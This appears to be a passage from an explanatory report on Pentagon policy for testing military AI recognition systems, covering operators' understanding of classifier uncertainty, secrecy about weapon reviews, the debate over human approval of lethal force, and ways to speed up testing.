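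The department agreed to give the council a charter and to address the staff shortage, but it had done neither by 22 October. GAO also asked Congress to consider ordering the department to act on older recommendations, including one on identifying its AI workforce that was still open in September 2025.

### Are there any published results?

No well-known published test has measured how well operators understood the uncertainty of a recognition system in service. The closest evidence comes from experiments such as the Army's augmented reality study, which used simulated software and measured soldiers' decisions. Classified reports or little-known public ones may contain relevant results.

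The Pentagon says little about how it reviews individual weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a spokesperson refused to discuss any particular system. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the department as largely unforthcoming.

Some secrecy is justified, because an enemy who learned that operators trust a classifier too much in haze could exploit this. But the department could publish less sensitive facts, such as how many systems it has tested for operators' understanding and how many needed changes as a result. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether the department is doing this testing.

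### Is human approval enough?

The Pentagon holds that humans make lethal decisions under existing law and are accountable for them. The June memorandum makes commanders and agency heads responsible for lawful use. Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that it places accountability in the chain of command, not with outside regulators. An article in War on the Rocks adds that people exercise judgement when they authorise force before launching a weapon, and that even existing conventional weapons lack continuous human oversight.

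Hegseth also argued, in a January 2026 speech, that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Delay does have a downside. If a new classifier made half as many mistakes as the one in service, six extra months of testing would mean six more months with the worse one. Soldiers could also die waiting for a defence against drones.

Critics reply that approval means little if the person giving it can't judge the output. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that appropriate human judgement requires a robust understanding of where a system works and where it doesn't, which depends on development, rigorous testing and training. Senator Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, asked how the revised directive would prevent friendly fire and questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks.

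Another Arizona senator, Mark Kelly, added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in charge of lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). The provision addresses weapons that might fire without a person's decision. It would not by itself protect the school bus in the CDAO's video example, because a person authorised that shot.

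The Pentagon and many of its critics agree that a person should be responsible for the decision, but they disagree about how much evidence the department needs, before it fields a system, that this person can tell when a label is doubtful. The law doesn't settle this, because an operator can follow every rule in good faith and still be wrong about the software.

### Faster testing

Some recent Pentagon policies try to save time without dropping tests. In a September 2026 memo on defences against drones, Hegseth tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, officials must reuse another service's test results when those results apply to the same threat, and can give interim approval when tests point to a low or manageable risk. Under the memo, a system counts as a success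 only if operators have the training and permission to use it lawfully and safely.

Armed services can reuse each other's test results more easily for software than for operators. If the Navy has measured how often a classifier mistakes a small aircraft for a drone, the Army may not need to repeat the trial in the same conditions. But the Navy's results for its operators may not apply to soldiers with different training, screens and orders. The Army could reuse the Navy's software results and spend the time saved on testing a small group of its own operators.

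A new software instruction, described in ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*, calls for teams to plan tests early and connect operational evaluations to the automated process that delivers updates. That process could compare old and new versions on recorded scenes, so testers would know which conditions to retest with operators after each update.

Interim approvals could also depend on what operators understand. In the hypothetical example of clear air and haze, the department could let crews use the software in clear air immediately but require a second look at every label in haze until a new display or better training had corrected operators' expectations.
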